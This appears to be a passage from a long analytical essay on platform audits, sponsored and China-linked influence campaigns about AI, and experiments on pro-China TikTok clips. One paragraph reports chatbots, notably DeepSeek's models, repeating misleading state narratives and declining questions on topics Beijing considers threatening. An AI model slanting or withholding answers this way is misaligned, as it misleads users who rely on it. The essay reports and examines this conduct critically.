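Some of the sorting rules also affect the results. Scenic pictures of Tiananmen Square that left out the massacre counted as favourable, while news reports about its anniversaries counted as neutral. Non-political videos from the Xinjiang diaspora counted as irrelevant, so an app popular with Uyghurs abroad could appear to suppress the subject. For "Xinjiang", the two analysts agreed only about three-quarters of the time on Instagram and YouTube.

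Study II tested whether users' tastes, as measured by likes and comments, could explain the pattern. On TikTok, favourable videos had fewer of both than critical videos, averaging about 28,000 likes against 114,000. Yet the searches returned 250 favourable videos and only 84 critical ones. Dividing the ratio of favourable to critical videos by the ratio of their likes gives a rough measure of the mismatch. On TikTok, favourable videos turned up about 12 times as often as likes would predict, compared with about 4 times on Instagram and 2.5 times on YouTube.

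The mismatch is suspicious, but it doesn't show that TikTok suppressed anything. Finkelstein and colleagues collected likes only for videos that the searches returned. To show suppression, they would have needed to find popular critical videos that were on TikTok but missing from the results. If TikTok users had posted few critical videos and a handful of those went viral, the result would look much the same. Total likes also depend on how many people saw a video, whereas ranking depends on how likely the next viewer is to react. A video with 100,000 likes from 10 million views does worse on that measure than one with 5,000 likes from 50,000 views.

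### TikTok's reply

TikTok's best-known response was to a preliminary version of the study, which the same research group published in August 2024. In *TikTok promotes pro-China bias on Tibet, Taiwan, Uyghurs*, a spokesperson told Radio Free Asia that the study was a "flawed experiment" designed to reach a false conclusion, and that fake accounts following a script do not reflect what real users experience. The spokesperson also objected that the study had not been peer reviewed. The peer-reviewed journal article came out in January 2025.

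The criticism of fake accounts is partly right, since hardly any teenager searches TikTok for "Xinjiang" and new accounts are a poor guide to an established user's feed. Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they call their findings preliminary because they did not register their predictions in advance. Other researchers have built more realistic tests. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), bots with US IP addresses watched about 500 videos a day for roughly a week.

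The Rutgers accounts followed nearly the same script on all three platforms, so their unnatural behaviour doesn't explain why TikTok returned so much less criticism than Instagram did. It might still make every result different from what real users see.

A stronger objection is that the platforms hold different videos. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised it against an earlier study, the Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023). That study counted hashtags and found Instagram had about twice as many posts as TikTok on ordinary subjects but more than ten times as many on subjects sensitive to Beijing. Cato pointed out that Instagram is much older and its users were posting about Tibet when Tibet was in the news. People who were students during the Tibetan uprising of 2008 probably still post about it more than people who were toddlers then. Cato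 added that none of this proves TikTok innocent. The Rutgers searches avoid part of the problem because they compare shares of results instead of totals, but an older stock of activist posts would still raise the share of Instagram's results that are critical of China.

Findings from test accounts also go out of date. Ibrahim, Jang and Aldahoul (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, ran 323 tests between April and November 2024. Accounts that started with Republican videos got about 11.8% more recommendations matching their side than those that started with Democratic ones. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 68 accounts run by language models and instead found a gradual drift in American politics towards videos from the opposing side. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits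 of TikTok* concluded that audits of the app often fail to reproduce and their findings hold only for a short time. A search result from July 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the app today, even if it was accurate then.

### Time on TikTok and views of China

Study III surveyed 1,214 Americans about their daily use of six platforms and had them rate ten countries' human rights records from 1 to 10. Heavier TikTok users rated China's record higher, by 0.18 points for each step up the scale of TikTok use after adjustment for other differences between users. They were also more likely to call China one of the world's most desirable travel destinations.

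More time on each of the other platforms also correlated with a better rating of China. The correlation was 0.28 for Instagram and 0.33 for TikTok, a difference that could be due to chance. Facebook use still predicted a better rating after the adjustments, which Finkelstein and colleagues do not explain. Facebook is not Chinese-owned, so the link for TikTok may not come from Chinese ownership either.

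The link could arise because people who already like China enjoy TikTok more, or because an interest such as Chinese fashion or learning Mandarin leads people both to spend more time on the app and to think better of the country. The survey's adjustments cover only what the researchers measured. The researchers also did not ask whether anyone had seen a video about China. Lee Jussim, one of the researchers, said in an interview that the survey showed "only the correlation, not a causal relationship" (Dolan, 2025, *Algorithmic manipulation?*). In the same interview, Jussim said that the Party exploits TikTok to advance its interests, which goes further than any of the three studies.

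To show that TikTok changed people's minds, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use it, or survey the same people before and after they start. Any change in the survey answers could still be due to something else that changed in people's lives at the same time.

### The same test in Poland

Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek (2026), in *Algorithm Manipulation*, adapted the Rutgers method for NASK, Poland's state research institute for cybersecurity. They created six TikTok accounts for Polish users aged up to 25. Between 16 July and 16 October 2025, three accounts searched each of six Polish terms twice a week, and the researchers recorded the first 20 results each time, about 9,600 entries in total. The number of distinct videos was smaller, because a video that stayed in the top 20 could be counted up to 81 times.

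| Search term, in Polish | Favourable | Neutral | Critical | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 59% | 37% | 1% | 3% |
| Tibet | 45% | 40% | 1% | 14% |
| Tiananmen Square Massacre | 6% | 10% | 77% | 7% |
| Taiwan | 0% | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Human rights in China | 35% | 1% | 34% | 30% |
| Re-education camps in China | 1% | 0% | 10% | 89% |

In both the Polish and American tests, searches for Xinjiang and Tibet returned almost no criticism. In the American test, 69% of TikTok's results for "Xinjiang" were irrelevant, whereas in the Polish test most were favourable, mainly travel videos. In Poland, irrelevant videos crowded the results mainly for "re-education camps in China", where many were about medicine or weight loss.

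The two studies disagree most clearly about Tiananmen, and their search terms may explain why. The Americans searched for "Tiananmen", which is also a tourist sight, and 20% of TikTok's results were critical. The Poles searched for "Tiananmen Square Massacre", a phrase that people who deny the massacre are unlikely to use, and 77% were critical. Krzyśpiak and colleagues suggest that TikTok may have deliberately left this topic alone to look impartial. That's possible, but by that reasoning, both a search full of criticism and a search with none would count as evidence of manipulation.

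They also conclude that a Polish user who searches for Xinjiang, Tibet, human rights or re-education camps would get overwhelmingly pro-Chinese content. Their figures support this only for Xinjiang and, less strongly, Tibet. Favourable and critical videos about human rights were almost equal in number, and 94% of the few relevant videos about the camps were critical.

This evidence is weaker than the Rutgers study's. Krzyśpiak and colleagues did not run the searches on any other platform or record likes or views. Without a comparison, they cannot tell whether the results reflect TikTok's ranking or the supply of videos in Polish, and they acknowledge that the number of propaganda channels on the app could be the cause. One of their observations points towards supply. Favourable videos about Xinjiang increased in September 2025, around the 70th anniversary of the region's founding, when Chinese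 state media were promoting it everywhere. An unbiased search engine would probably also have returned more of them that month.

### TikTok since its American sale

A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell its US business or face a ban, and a new joint venture took over the American app on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15%, according to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and users still have the same app, as Masnick, Bode and Gellis note on the technology blog Techdirt. The venture stores American users' data on Oracle's servers, reviews the code and sets the rules on what users can post, according to Fortune (2026).

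ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture. Silver Lake says the venture will retrain it on American users' data inside Oracle's cloud. Retraining could change what people see about China in either direction. If American users do react more to critical videos, a system that learns only from them might show more criticism. But retraining wouldn't necessarily remove any rule that someone wrote into the code by hand.

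In a May 2026 letter, Senator Edward Markey asked the TikTok venture, among other things, whether it would retrain the whole recommendation system or only parts of it. He complained that it had disclosed little in the four months since the sale. The letter cites a Justice Department official's estimate that TikTok's code runs to two billion lines, and Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years (Markey, 2026). Reviewers would also have to separate commercial tuning from political tuning, which might look alike in the code.

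The China audits don't cover the period since TikTok's US sale. The Rutgers searches date from July 2024, and the Polish ones ended in October 2025 and used the European app. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026) is an early study of the weeks around the sale, but it is about American politics. Eight academics tested users' complaints that the new owners were blocking posts critical of Trump. Posts on every subject they tracked, including recipes and the Oscars, fell almost to zero on 25 January and then recovered, which fits a data centre failure better than censorship. The study could not rule out smaller changes, and none of its keywords concerned China.

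Shortly afterwards, a spokesperson said the algorithm had not changed since the sale, according to WBHM's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary*. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight academics, replied that TikTok could say almost anything about its algorithm and "we can't verify it".

### YouTube, X and chatbots

Searches on American platforms can favour Beijing too. For *Winning the Web* (2022), Jessica Brandt and colleagues at the Brookings Institution and the Alliance for Securing Democracy ran the same searches every day for 120 days. At least one Chinese state outlet appeared in YouTube's top ten results for "Xinjiang" on 118 of those days. This is probably because state outlets post about Xinjiang constantly and most other news organisations don't. The Rutgers figures fit this, with 53% of YouTube's results for the same word favourable to the Party,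 compared with 24% of TikTok's.

The main research on X's algorithm concerns domestic politics. Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions, including on the war in Ukraine. So a ranking system can change opinions about a foreign conflict, but the experiment doesn't show which way it would shift views of China.

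Chatbots answer questions instead of choosing posts, and their answers about China vary with the language of the question and the country of the developer. Hannah Waight and colleagues found in 2025 that commercial chatbots described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English, and they linked this to Chinese state media in the training data. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that models from DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The centre is part of a government that wants American models to win, but its finding is plausible, and Krzyśpiak and colleagues also note that DeepSeek does not answer questions on the subjects Beijing considers most threatening. An American who asks an American chatbot about China in English will usually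 get the less flattering description.

### Whether the picture of China is worse or better

The Rutgers and Polish audits suggest that TikTok before 2026 made China look better to people who searched for its human rights abuses, mostly by omission. They don't show whether the ordinary feed did the same, or how TikTok compares with cable news or with X, where research on party hostility suggests that harsher posts would get more engagement.

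The two studies also barely cover perceived capability. Their search terms were about repression or disputed territory, which affect how hostile the Chinese government looks, and neither study included searches for Chinese AI, chips or robots. The Polish results offer a small clue about capability, because many favourable videos about Xinjiang and Tibet promoted economic development or renewable energy. A user who sees those videos but not the critical ones might think China is more advanced and less menacing.

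Audits provide little evidence of how often people see these videos. Suppose someone watches 100 videos a day and one in a thousand concerns China, or three a month. If 47% of those were critical, as in Instagram's search results, the person would see about 1.4 critical videos a month. At TikTok's 8%, they would see about 0.2. That difference of just over one video a month would be hard to notice next to an evening of news about tariffs. For someone who follows Chinese politics and sees three videos about China a day, the difference would be more than thirty critical videos a month. The one-in-a-thousand figure is hypothetical, and finding the real one would require counting the videos about China in viewing histories donated by ordinary users.

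## Paid and AI-generated content about the rival

Some of the content that recommendation algorithms rank comes from sponsored campaigns. In the spring of 2026, two campaigns about AI with opposing aims came to light within about six weeks of each other. An American group was paying influencers to warn that China might win the AI race, which gave people a reason to want faster AI development. Accounts in China were using ChatGPT to write posts, supposedly by Americans, that blamed data centres for high electricity bills, which gave people a reason to want less AI development.

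### Build American AI's influencers

Build American AI is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future's backers include OpenAI co-founder and president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell whose money paid for a particular video. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported at the launch that the group would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring, mainly to argue that Washington, not the states, should regulate AI. The heads of Leading the Future told Axios that they would challenge "misinformation" from groups trying to undermine the country's ability to lead.

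In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was also paying social media influencers. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (People's Daily Online, 2026) summarizes her article at length. According to that summary, influencers first praised American AI as innovative and superior, then described Chinese AI as a danger to national security, privacy, jobs and young people. Marketing agencies offered them about $5,000 for a TikTok video, and the campaign also ran on Instagram. In one sample script, the influencer has "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States in AI, and says that if China wins, it could get personal data "from me and my kids" and take American jobs. The script ends by declaring support for "Team USA".

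The script condenses the race narrative into a few lines, with a contest, a penalty for losing and a side to join. It raises both parts of threat perception by claiming that China is close to winning and would use its win against the viewer's family. It seems to be written for parents, though People's Daily Online says the campaign targeted young people.

Some of the influencers did not disclose who was paying them. Insiders at the marketing firm told Lorenz that the aim was to "subtly shift public debate". Videos with a concealed sponsor count as an influence operation, whoever the sponsor is. One difference from a foreign operation is that real people are speaking to their compatriots under their own names.

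People's Daily Online belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper and has a strong incentive to make the campaign sound sinister, but American reporting supports the general picture. Philip Dowdell followed shortened links in more than 8,000 posts, mostly on X, for Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026). The links passed through a tracking address that seems to belong to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. Most of the posts were unrelated to AI, but Dowdell concluded that the firm had probably paid more than 80 influencers to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Few of these posts mentioned a sponsor, though one carried an advertising label naming Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

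Several of the campaigns that Dowdell found promoted selling Nvidia's chips to China, so not all paid content in America makes China look dangerous.

Leading the Future also buys election adverts. According to The Texas Tribune, one of its committees spent about $372,000 airing an advert for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress. The advert praised Gober's support for investment in technology to "defeat China" and never mentioned AI. Most adverts from AI-funded committees don't mention AI, and the Tribune points to polls in which most voters are sceptical of AI and don't want data centres nearby. The people who write these adverts apparently think that a message about defeating China appeals to voters more than one about AI.

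The committees that want stricter rules have not backed opponents of the race either. Two of them are aligned with Public First Action, a nonprofit to which Anthropic gave $20 million. One spent about $234,000 supporting Alex Mealer, who favours American dominance over China in AI. The other backed the Democrat Colin Allred, who wants export controls on chips to win the race.

### The two China-linked campaigns

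OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published on 10 June 2026, describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.

OpenAI named one cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". Its users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and asked for output in English and Chinese. They used VPNs to disguise their location because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. They also had ChatGPT polish internal work reports, which described how to build accounts that a platform would not detect. OpenAI judged that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments.

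Much of what the users generated concerned capacity auctions, in which the operator of a power grid pays plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. They asked for comments and comic strips arguing that data centres were pushing up auction prices and that ordinary households ended up paying. Accounts on X then posted the results next to links to real news stories. The accounts were deceptive about who was speaking, but when X later exposed some of them, it did not call any of their claims false. The same team asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, but the model refused to write the personal attacks.

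The users in the other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", asked for cartoons and short comments in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, accusing the United States of trying to dominate technology and betraying its allies. They wanted the cartoons to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One cartoon, described in Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, shows Trump swinging a mallet marked "Tech Dominance" at a wall marked "Global Future". The prompts used the vocabulary of China's police system, and one user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI could not work out which institution the users belonged to.

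OpenAI also connected this cluster to X accounts claiming that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, which OpenAI says never happened. Those accounts had not posted any text that its models wrote. OpenAI inferred the connection because they reposted the tariff accounts and quoted the same unrelated post within hours of them. That is weaker evidence than the prompts, which OpenAI could read directly but outsiders cannot check.

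### How OpenAI rated their reach

OpenAI used a scale that its lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, devised before joining the company. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) starts from the premise that researchers watching a live operation can't measure changes in opinion. But they can see whether a message spreads beyond the community where someone first planted it, which Nimmo calls a breakout.

| Category | How far the message gets | Nimmo's example |
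|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | 15,000 tweets against Polish protesters in 2017, which died out within hours |
| Two | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout | Spamouflage, a pro-China network whose accounts mostly reacted to each other |
| Three | Breakouts on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before news outlets covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it | A false story from a fake Iranian-run website, which Reuters briefly reported |
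| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | WikiLeaks offering to publish emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats in 2016 |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The resignation of the Democratic Party's chair over those emails |

OpenAI put the activity in Category One. Most of the posts it identified had little or no visible engagement. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns, but neither rating implies a genuine audience of any size. Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already" and said OpenAI saw no sign that the attempt to interfere in it had succeeded.

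The scale records how far a message spreads, not whether it persuades anyone, and it can miss operations that work quietly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points to a commercial service that Anthropic caught in 2025 using its AI model, Claude, to run fake personas for paying clients. Anthropic said that operations built on relationships and joining communities need a different measure. Some of the data centre team's work reports included similar plans for trustworthy everyday personas on Facebook, so a low rating for its posts on X doesn't show what it might have done with more time.

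### How exposing a failure can feed the race narrative

American politicians were blaming China for opposition to data centres before OpenAI published its report. WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that in May the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said places trying to build data centres were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda. In early June, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and the White House about foreign campaigns. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate the day OpenAI's report came out. In his letter, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), Cotton tied the issue to keeping "America's AI advantage".

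OpenAI's report added a documented case to these claims. Five days later, FDD cited the report in its call for sanctions and also suggested visa restrictions.

The pattern repeated in August, with less information. X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy. X did not report how many people had seen the posts. *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy*, by Berrien in the conservative Daily Wire, led with the 200,000 figure. The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) also went well beyond the evidence, although the article described the opposition to data centers as organic.

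Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, then looked for the posts in an archive of suspended X accounts. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found 90 posts under a hashtag visible in X's screenshots, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had no engagement, while X's announcement had 3.2 million views. Searching for one hashtag won't find everything that 200 accounts posted, but some of the images matched ones OpenAI had published in June, so this was probably the campaign OpenAI had already rated a failure.

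The timing also makes it unlikely that the posts changed opinion. In University of Pennsylvania surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 points, to 61%, between February or March and early August, after the posts that Linvill found had stopped. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had just frozen data centre construction there and said the decision had nothing to do with China.

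Even so, the accounts came up at a House hearing in September. IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026) reports that Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, cited X's figures as evidence of a Chinese effort "to turn American public opinion against AI and data centers". Lyman also linked a network of nonprofits supported by a businessman in Shanghai to delays or cuts affecting about $23.6 billion of projects, but warned against treating every opponent as part of a foreign campaign, because Americans have genuine concerns about electricity, water and land. WIRED's reporting gives reason to doubt an earlier report by the institute, because some of that report's evidence of a Chinese media campaign consisted of stories about energy costs, which American outlets cover constantly.

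On Nimmo's scale, the posts never spread beyond a handful of fake accounts. But a Washington think tank and a witness at a House hearing both cited them as evidence of a Chinese campaign against American AI. Once people see opposition to a data centre as Chinese sabotage, they see an argument over electricity bills as part of the race, and a town that votes for a pause as helping China.

Much the same thing happened in reverse with Lorenz's investigation, which People's Daily Online used to argue that Americans hype a Chinese AI threat "from top to bottom". It grouped the paid influencers with an intelligence assessment, a congressional hearing and a government evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It connects them on the grounds that the influencers' scripts resemble the official language, but that would also be true if a marketing firm had simply read the news. The article is in English, so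 it is better evidence of what Beijing tells foreigners than of what Chinese people read.

### OpenAI's interest, and the case for disclosure

OpenAI needs data centres, and its report describes them as part of "a foundation of US technological leadership". It also warns that distrust of American technology companies could help Beijing gain an advantage in AI. The report is about attempts to manipulate the AI debate, but it contains a version of the race narrative itself. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a leading backer of the network that set up Build American AI. His donations are not the company's, and Build American AI does not disclose its donors, so this doesn't show that OpenAI had any part in the influencer campaign. But people close to OpenAI stood to gain both from exposing covert Chinese posts and from videos that warned about China.

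X's owner, Elon Musk, also has AI businesses that depend on data centres. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese data centre propaganda came from a technology company with a "vested interest". Graphika, a social media analysis firm outside those companies, tracked opposition to data centres for a year and told WIRED that Americans were leading it. The exceptions were a network of AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and some Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh and possibly only for advertising money.

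There is still a case for OpenAI having gone public. Renée DiResta, who helped run the Stanford Internet Observatory's investigations of such networks, argues for publishing in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. Removing a failed operation stops its accounts from building up credibility for a later attempt. Publishing the details also lets other people measure how badly it failed, and DiResta warns that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." In 2022, before platforms largely stopped sharing such data, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. About 84% of the 705,864 tweets had no likes.

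The events of 2026 mostly support that argument. OpenAI published examples, explained its reasoning and said the campaign had no meaningful reach, all of which sceptics could quote against the politicians. X published a large number with few details, and an outside researcher had to put the number in proportion. Politicians were making claims about foreign money and propaganda before either disclosure, so those claims would have been harder to check if the companies had said nothing. DiResta also has a stake, since the observatory closed under political pressure and the article defends its record, but the suggestion that companies should release the data to people with nothing to gain from data centres doesn't depend on trusting DiResta.

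### AI-generated videos of the rival

The data centre posts attacked American AI. Other AI-generated content shows the rival country itself, and some of it has found an audience.

Chinese state media have turned to AI cartoons to mock the United States. Reuters' *Robots, fraught consumers star in China AI videos mocking tariffs* (2025) describes a video that CGTN, China's English-language state broadcaster, released during the tariff dispute of April 2025. In it, an automated voice sings over pictures of an American woman staring at an empty fork. By 2026 the usual character was an eagle. *China's state media turns to social media and AI* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Star, describes a five-minute martial arts film about the war in Iran from the state broadcaster CCTV, in which a white eagle's army attacks a group of Persian cats. The film went viral in China. It also got more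 than a million views on X within days, but only after a user there added English subtitles.

State backing alone doesn't produce that result. In January 2026 CCTV released an AI-generated parody song in English about American military interventions. It collected more than 2.1 million likes on Douyin in China. Fake accounts promoted it on X, where it attracted almost no genuine attention, according to DFRLab's *AI, memes, and hashtags* (2026). The two videos aren't a controlled comparison, but they suggest that a clip's reach abroad depends more on whether people there want to share it than on how hard its makers promote it. Both videos portray the United States as a bully and contain little about its technology, so they bear on perceived intent much more than on perceived capability.

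Pro-China videos aimed at Americans more often concern capability. In early 2025, FDD's *AI-Generated Imitation of Elon Musk Pushes China's Propaganda on YouTube* described a channel on which a fake Musk presented China as technologically and economically superior. The channel had drawn almost two million views in under two months. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute exposed in 2023, focused on the same theme, and its more than 4,500 videos drew 120 million views. But Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found little organic engagement. Some of the videos had no comments, and fake accounts probably wrote many of the comments on others. View counts also don't distinguish interested viewers from bots or people who left after a few seconds.

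The most alarming videos may have had no political sponsor. In February 2026 a clip spread in at least nine languages that seemed to show Chinese humanoid robots firing machine guns on a shooting range. *Fact check* (Steinwehr, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW, found that the clip was AI-generated. In one shot a robot walks through a pile of sandbags. A user had posted the clip on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, with a label identifying it as AI-generated, and had marked a similar video as entertainment. Other people reposted both videos elsewhere without the labels, and someone edited the second to look like a report from China's military television channel. One post on X had more than 1.5 million views, and another, with the words "ITS REAL!!!", had more than 680,000.

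Anyone who believed those clips, which no government or lobby had to pay for, would overestimate how advanced China is and think it was preparing to use its robots in a war. The clips are easier to believe because humanoid robots already direct traffic in some Chinese cities.

### What AI has changed and what it hasn't

AI has made content cheaper, faster to produce and easier to translate, so a few people can now do work that once needed many writers who knew the languages. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe a network, very likely in China, that used AI to summarise and translate CGTN articles for 11 websites and 16 social media accounts, in languages including English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. The ChatGPT users in OpenAI's report asked for comments in bulk and for code to log in to several platforms automatically.

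The quality has mostly stayed poor. The translation network left CGTN's logo on some of its pictures, which gave away the source. The Russian, Chinese and other operations that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed had limited reach among real users. In June 2025, Nimmo similarly observed in WGBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* that using AI did not generally get these operations more engagement. The quality may be improving. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* (full report available on request) finds that pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X have begun to use AI images and translation more skilfully, but better-looking posts could still go unread.

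A new account struggles to get attention because it has no followers, and a feed that ranks posts by expected engagement is unlikely to show its posts to anyone. Generating a thousand more posts doesn't solve that. Influencers already have an audience, which is what Build American AI was paying for. At $5,000 a video, $1 million buys 200 videos from people whom viewers have chosen to follow.

AI-generated channels can also attract viewers by giving them what they were already looking for. A coordinated network of YouTube channels about the war in Ukraine, with synthetic presenters and fabricated headlines, attracted nearly two billion views, according to DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026). In May and June 2026, Graphika found more than 140 YouTube channels with deepfakes impersonating journalists and other commentators on world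 affairs. Graphika's *Pundit by Prompt* suggests that advertising money may motivate some of the channels. The office of John Mearsheimer, an American scholar of great-power rivalry, counted 43 channels using his likeness, according to Prothom Alo's *US academic John Mearsheimer fights to purge his AI deepfakes*.

Researchers can only count the operations that someone has caught, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. A skilful campaign with a real following might never appear in a report like OpenAI's. The evidence that covert AI-generated posts get little attention is therefore strong for the known campaigns but weaker for covert campaigns in general.

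## What experiments find when people watch content about a rival

The fake accounts that OpenAI and X exposed reached almost nobody, but popular influencers have an audience. Incerti and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether their videos change how people see a rival, by showing Americans real pro-China clips in a copy of TikTok.

### The pro-China accounts on TikTok

The researchers first looked for the people who make such videos. In February 2025, searches for "#China" led them to 40,684 videos from 23,442 accounts. They then checked by hand every account that mentioned China in at least 15% of its sampled videos. They counted an account as a pro-China influencer if three or more of its ten latest videos were about China, it portrayed the country positively, and it wasn't a known state media outlet. Only 204 accounts, fewer than 1% of the total, met these criteria, and another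 24 belonged to state media.

About 10% of the influencers' videos had at least 2.5 million views, compared with about 5% of state media's. But Incerti and colleagues don't report how often such videos appear in users' feeds, and a hashtag search couldn't measure this because it doesn't show which videos the app recommends.

The paper's title calls this an influence operation, which goes beyond the evidence. The criteria include anyone who repeatedly praises China, and the researchers could not tell whether a government was paying them. Many influencers wouldn't need a sponsor. The researchers estimate that accounts that qualified for TikTok's payments for views typically earned $400 to $800 a month, and the most successful at least $62,000.

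### The experiment and its results

The 8,600 participants came from a commercial survey panel, balanced by age, gender, ethnicity and region. The consent form warned them that they might see material from the Chinese government. They answered questions about themselves, then spent four minutes in the app. One in five had to watch whatever came up, while the rest could swipe past videos, as on the real TikTok.

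The experiment also randomly assigned people to influencer, state media or placebo videos, with about a third in each group. The placebo videos were nature scenes or clips from popular entertainment accounts. The app mixed placebo videos with the China clips for people who could skip.

Afterwards, participants rated China on a four-point scale from very unfavourable to very favourable and said how much they agreed with a list of statements. The table shows how the answers differed from the placebo group's. An asterisk marks differences unlikely to be due to chance, before any correction for testing many outcomes.

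| | Influencers, free to skip | Influencers, forced | State media, free to skip | State media, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability towards China | +0.21* | +0.17* | −0.09* | −0.09 |
| China is a world leader in technology | +0.24* | +0.29* | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| China is an enemy of the US | −0.08 | −0.26* | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| The US should cooperate closely with China on trade | +0.11* | +0.27* | +0.06 | +0.22* |

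The influencers' effect of 0.21 is equivalent to 21 in every 100 people moving up one step, for example from somewhat unfavourable to somewhat favourable. Forcing people to watch did not inflate this effect, but it more than doubled the influencers' effect on support for trade cooperation.

Chinese state media clips made people like China less and left them more upset and less inspired, although Incerti and colleagues had predicted that the clips would also improve China's image. Yet those viewers were no more likely than the placebo group to call China an enemy. The margin of error allows for a rise of up to about 0.14 among people free to skip, but the result suggests that favourability is not a reliable measure of perceived threat, because people can come to dislike a country without finding it more dangerous.

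Among people who could skip the content, an experiment of this size would reliably detect only a change of about 0.14 or more on the enemy question, so the influencers' 0.08 change could still be a real effect.

The researchers offered everyone a link to an Amnesty International petition that commemorates the Tiananmen killings and condemns the Chinese government. This was their only measure of behaviour, and none of the videos, including the pro-China clips, changed how likely people were to click. Four minutes of trains and skylines may be too little to change what people are willing to do, or viewers may admire Chinese trains and still condemn the killings.

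### Effects per person and per minute

The 0.21 is an intent-to-treat estimate, which compares everyone who got a feed with influencer clips in it against everyone who got a placebo feed, whether or not they watched the clips. Suppose ten people get each feed, and afterwards the influencer group averages 2.2 on the favourability scale and the placebo group 2.0. The intent-to-treat estimate is 0.2, even if three people in the influencer group swiped past every clip about China. This is the right number for predicting the effect of putting such videos in people's feeds, because real users also skip videos.

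The intent-to-treat estimate is less informative about how strongly the videos affect people who watch them. Comparing heavy watchers with light watchers would be misleading, because someone who sits through a video about Chinese trains may have liked China to begin with. Researchers divide the intent-to-treat estimate by the extra minutes of Chinese content that the feed led people to watch. If the estimate is 0.2 and people watched two extra minutes on average, the per-minute estimate is 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1. The feeds were assigned at random, so differences in what people thought beforehand should roughly cancel out.

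In the real experiment, each extra minute of influencer clips raised favourability by about 0.1, and each extra minute of state media lowered it by about 0.05. Combined with the intent-to-treat figures, these estimates imply that people who were free to skip spent about half of their four minutes on the Chinese content.

The method assumes that a feed affects people only through the minutes they watch, but someone who swipes away from a clip of a Chinese ambassador after two seconds may still be irritated. The per-minute figure is also an average over one short session. The effect must level off at some point, because at 0.1 points a minute, half an hour of clips would move a viewer from the bottom of the scale to the top.

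### Clips that worked and clips that backfired

The influencer clip with the largest effect, 0.38, showed a Chinese influencer explaining why China has no homelessness. A travel guide to Chengdu and a video of a family electric car had the next largest effects. Clips of an American businessman praising Chinese manufacturing and a tour of a luxury desert hotel were also effective. Whether the influencer was Chinese or Western made no significant difference.

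Several of the state media clips that backfired showed Chinese power or criticised the United States. One showed Chinese troops marching through Moscow on Victory Day, and others showed the foreign ministry attacking Trump's tariffs and accusing Washington of spying. The clip with the worst result, though, showed a policeman trying to control monkeys on a country road.

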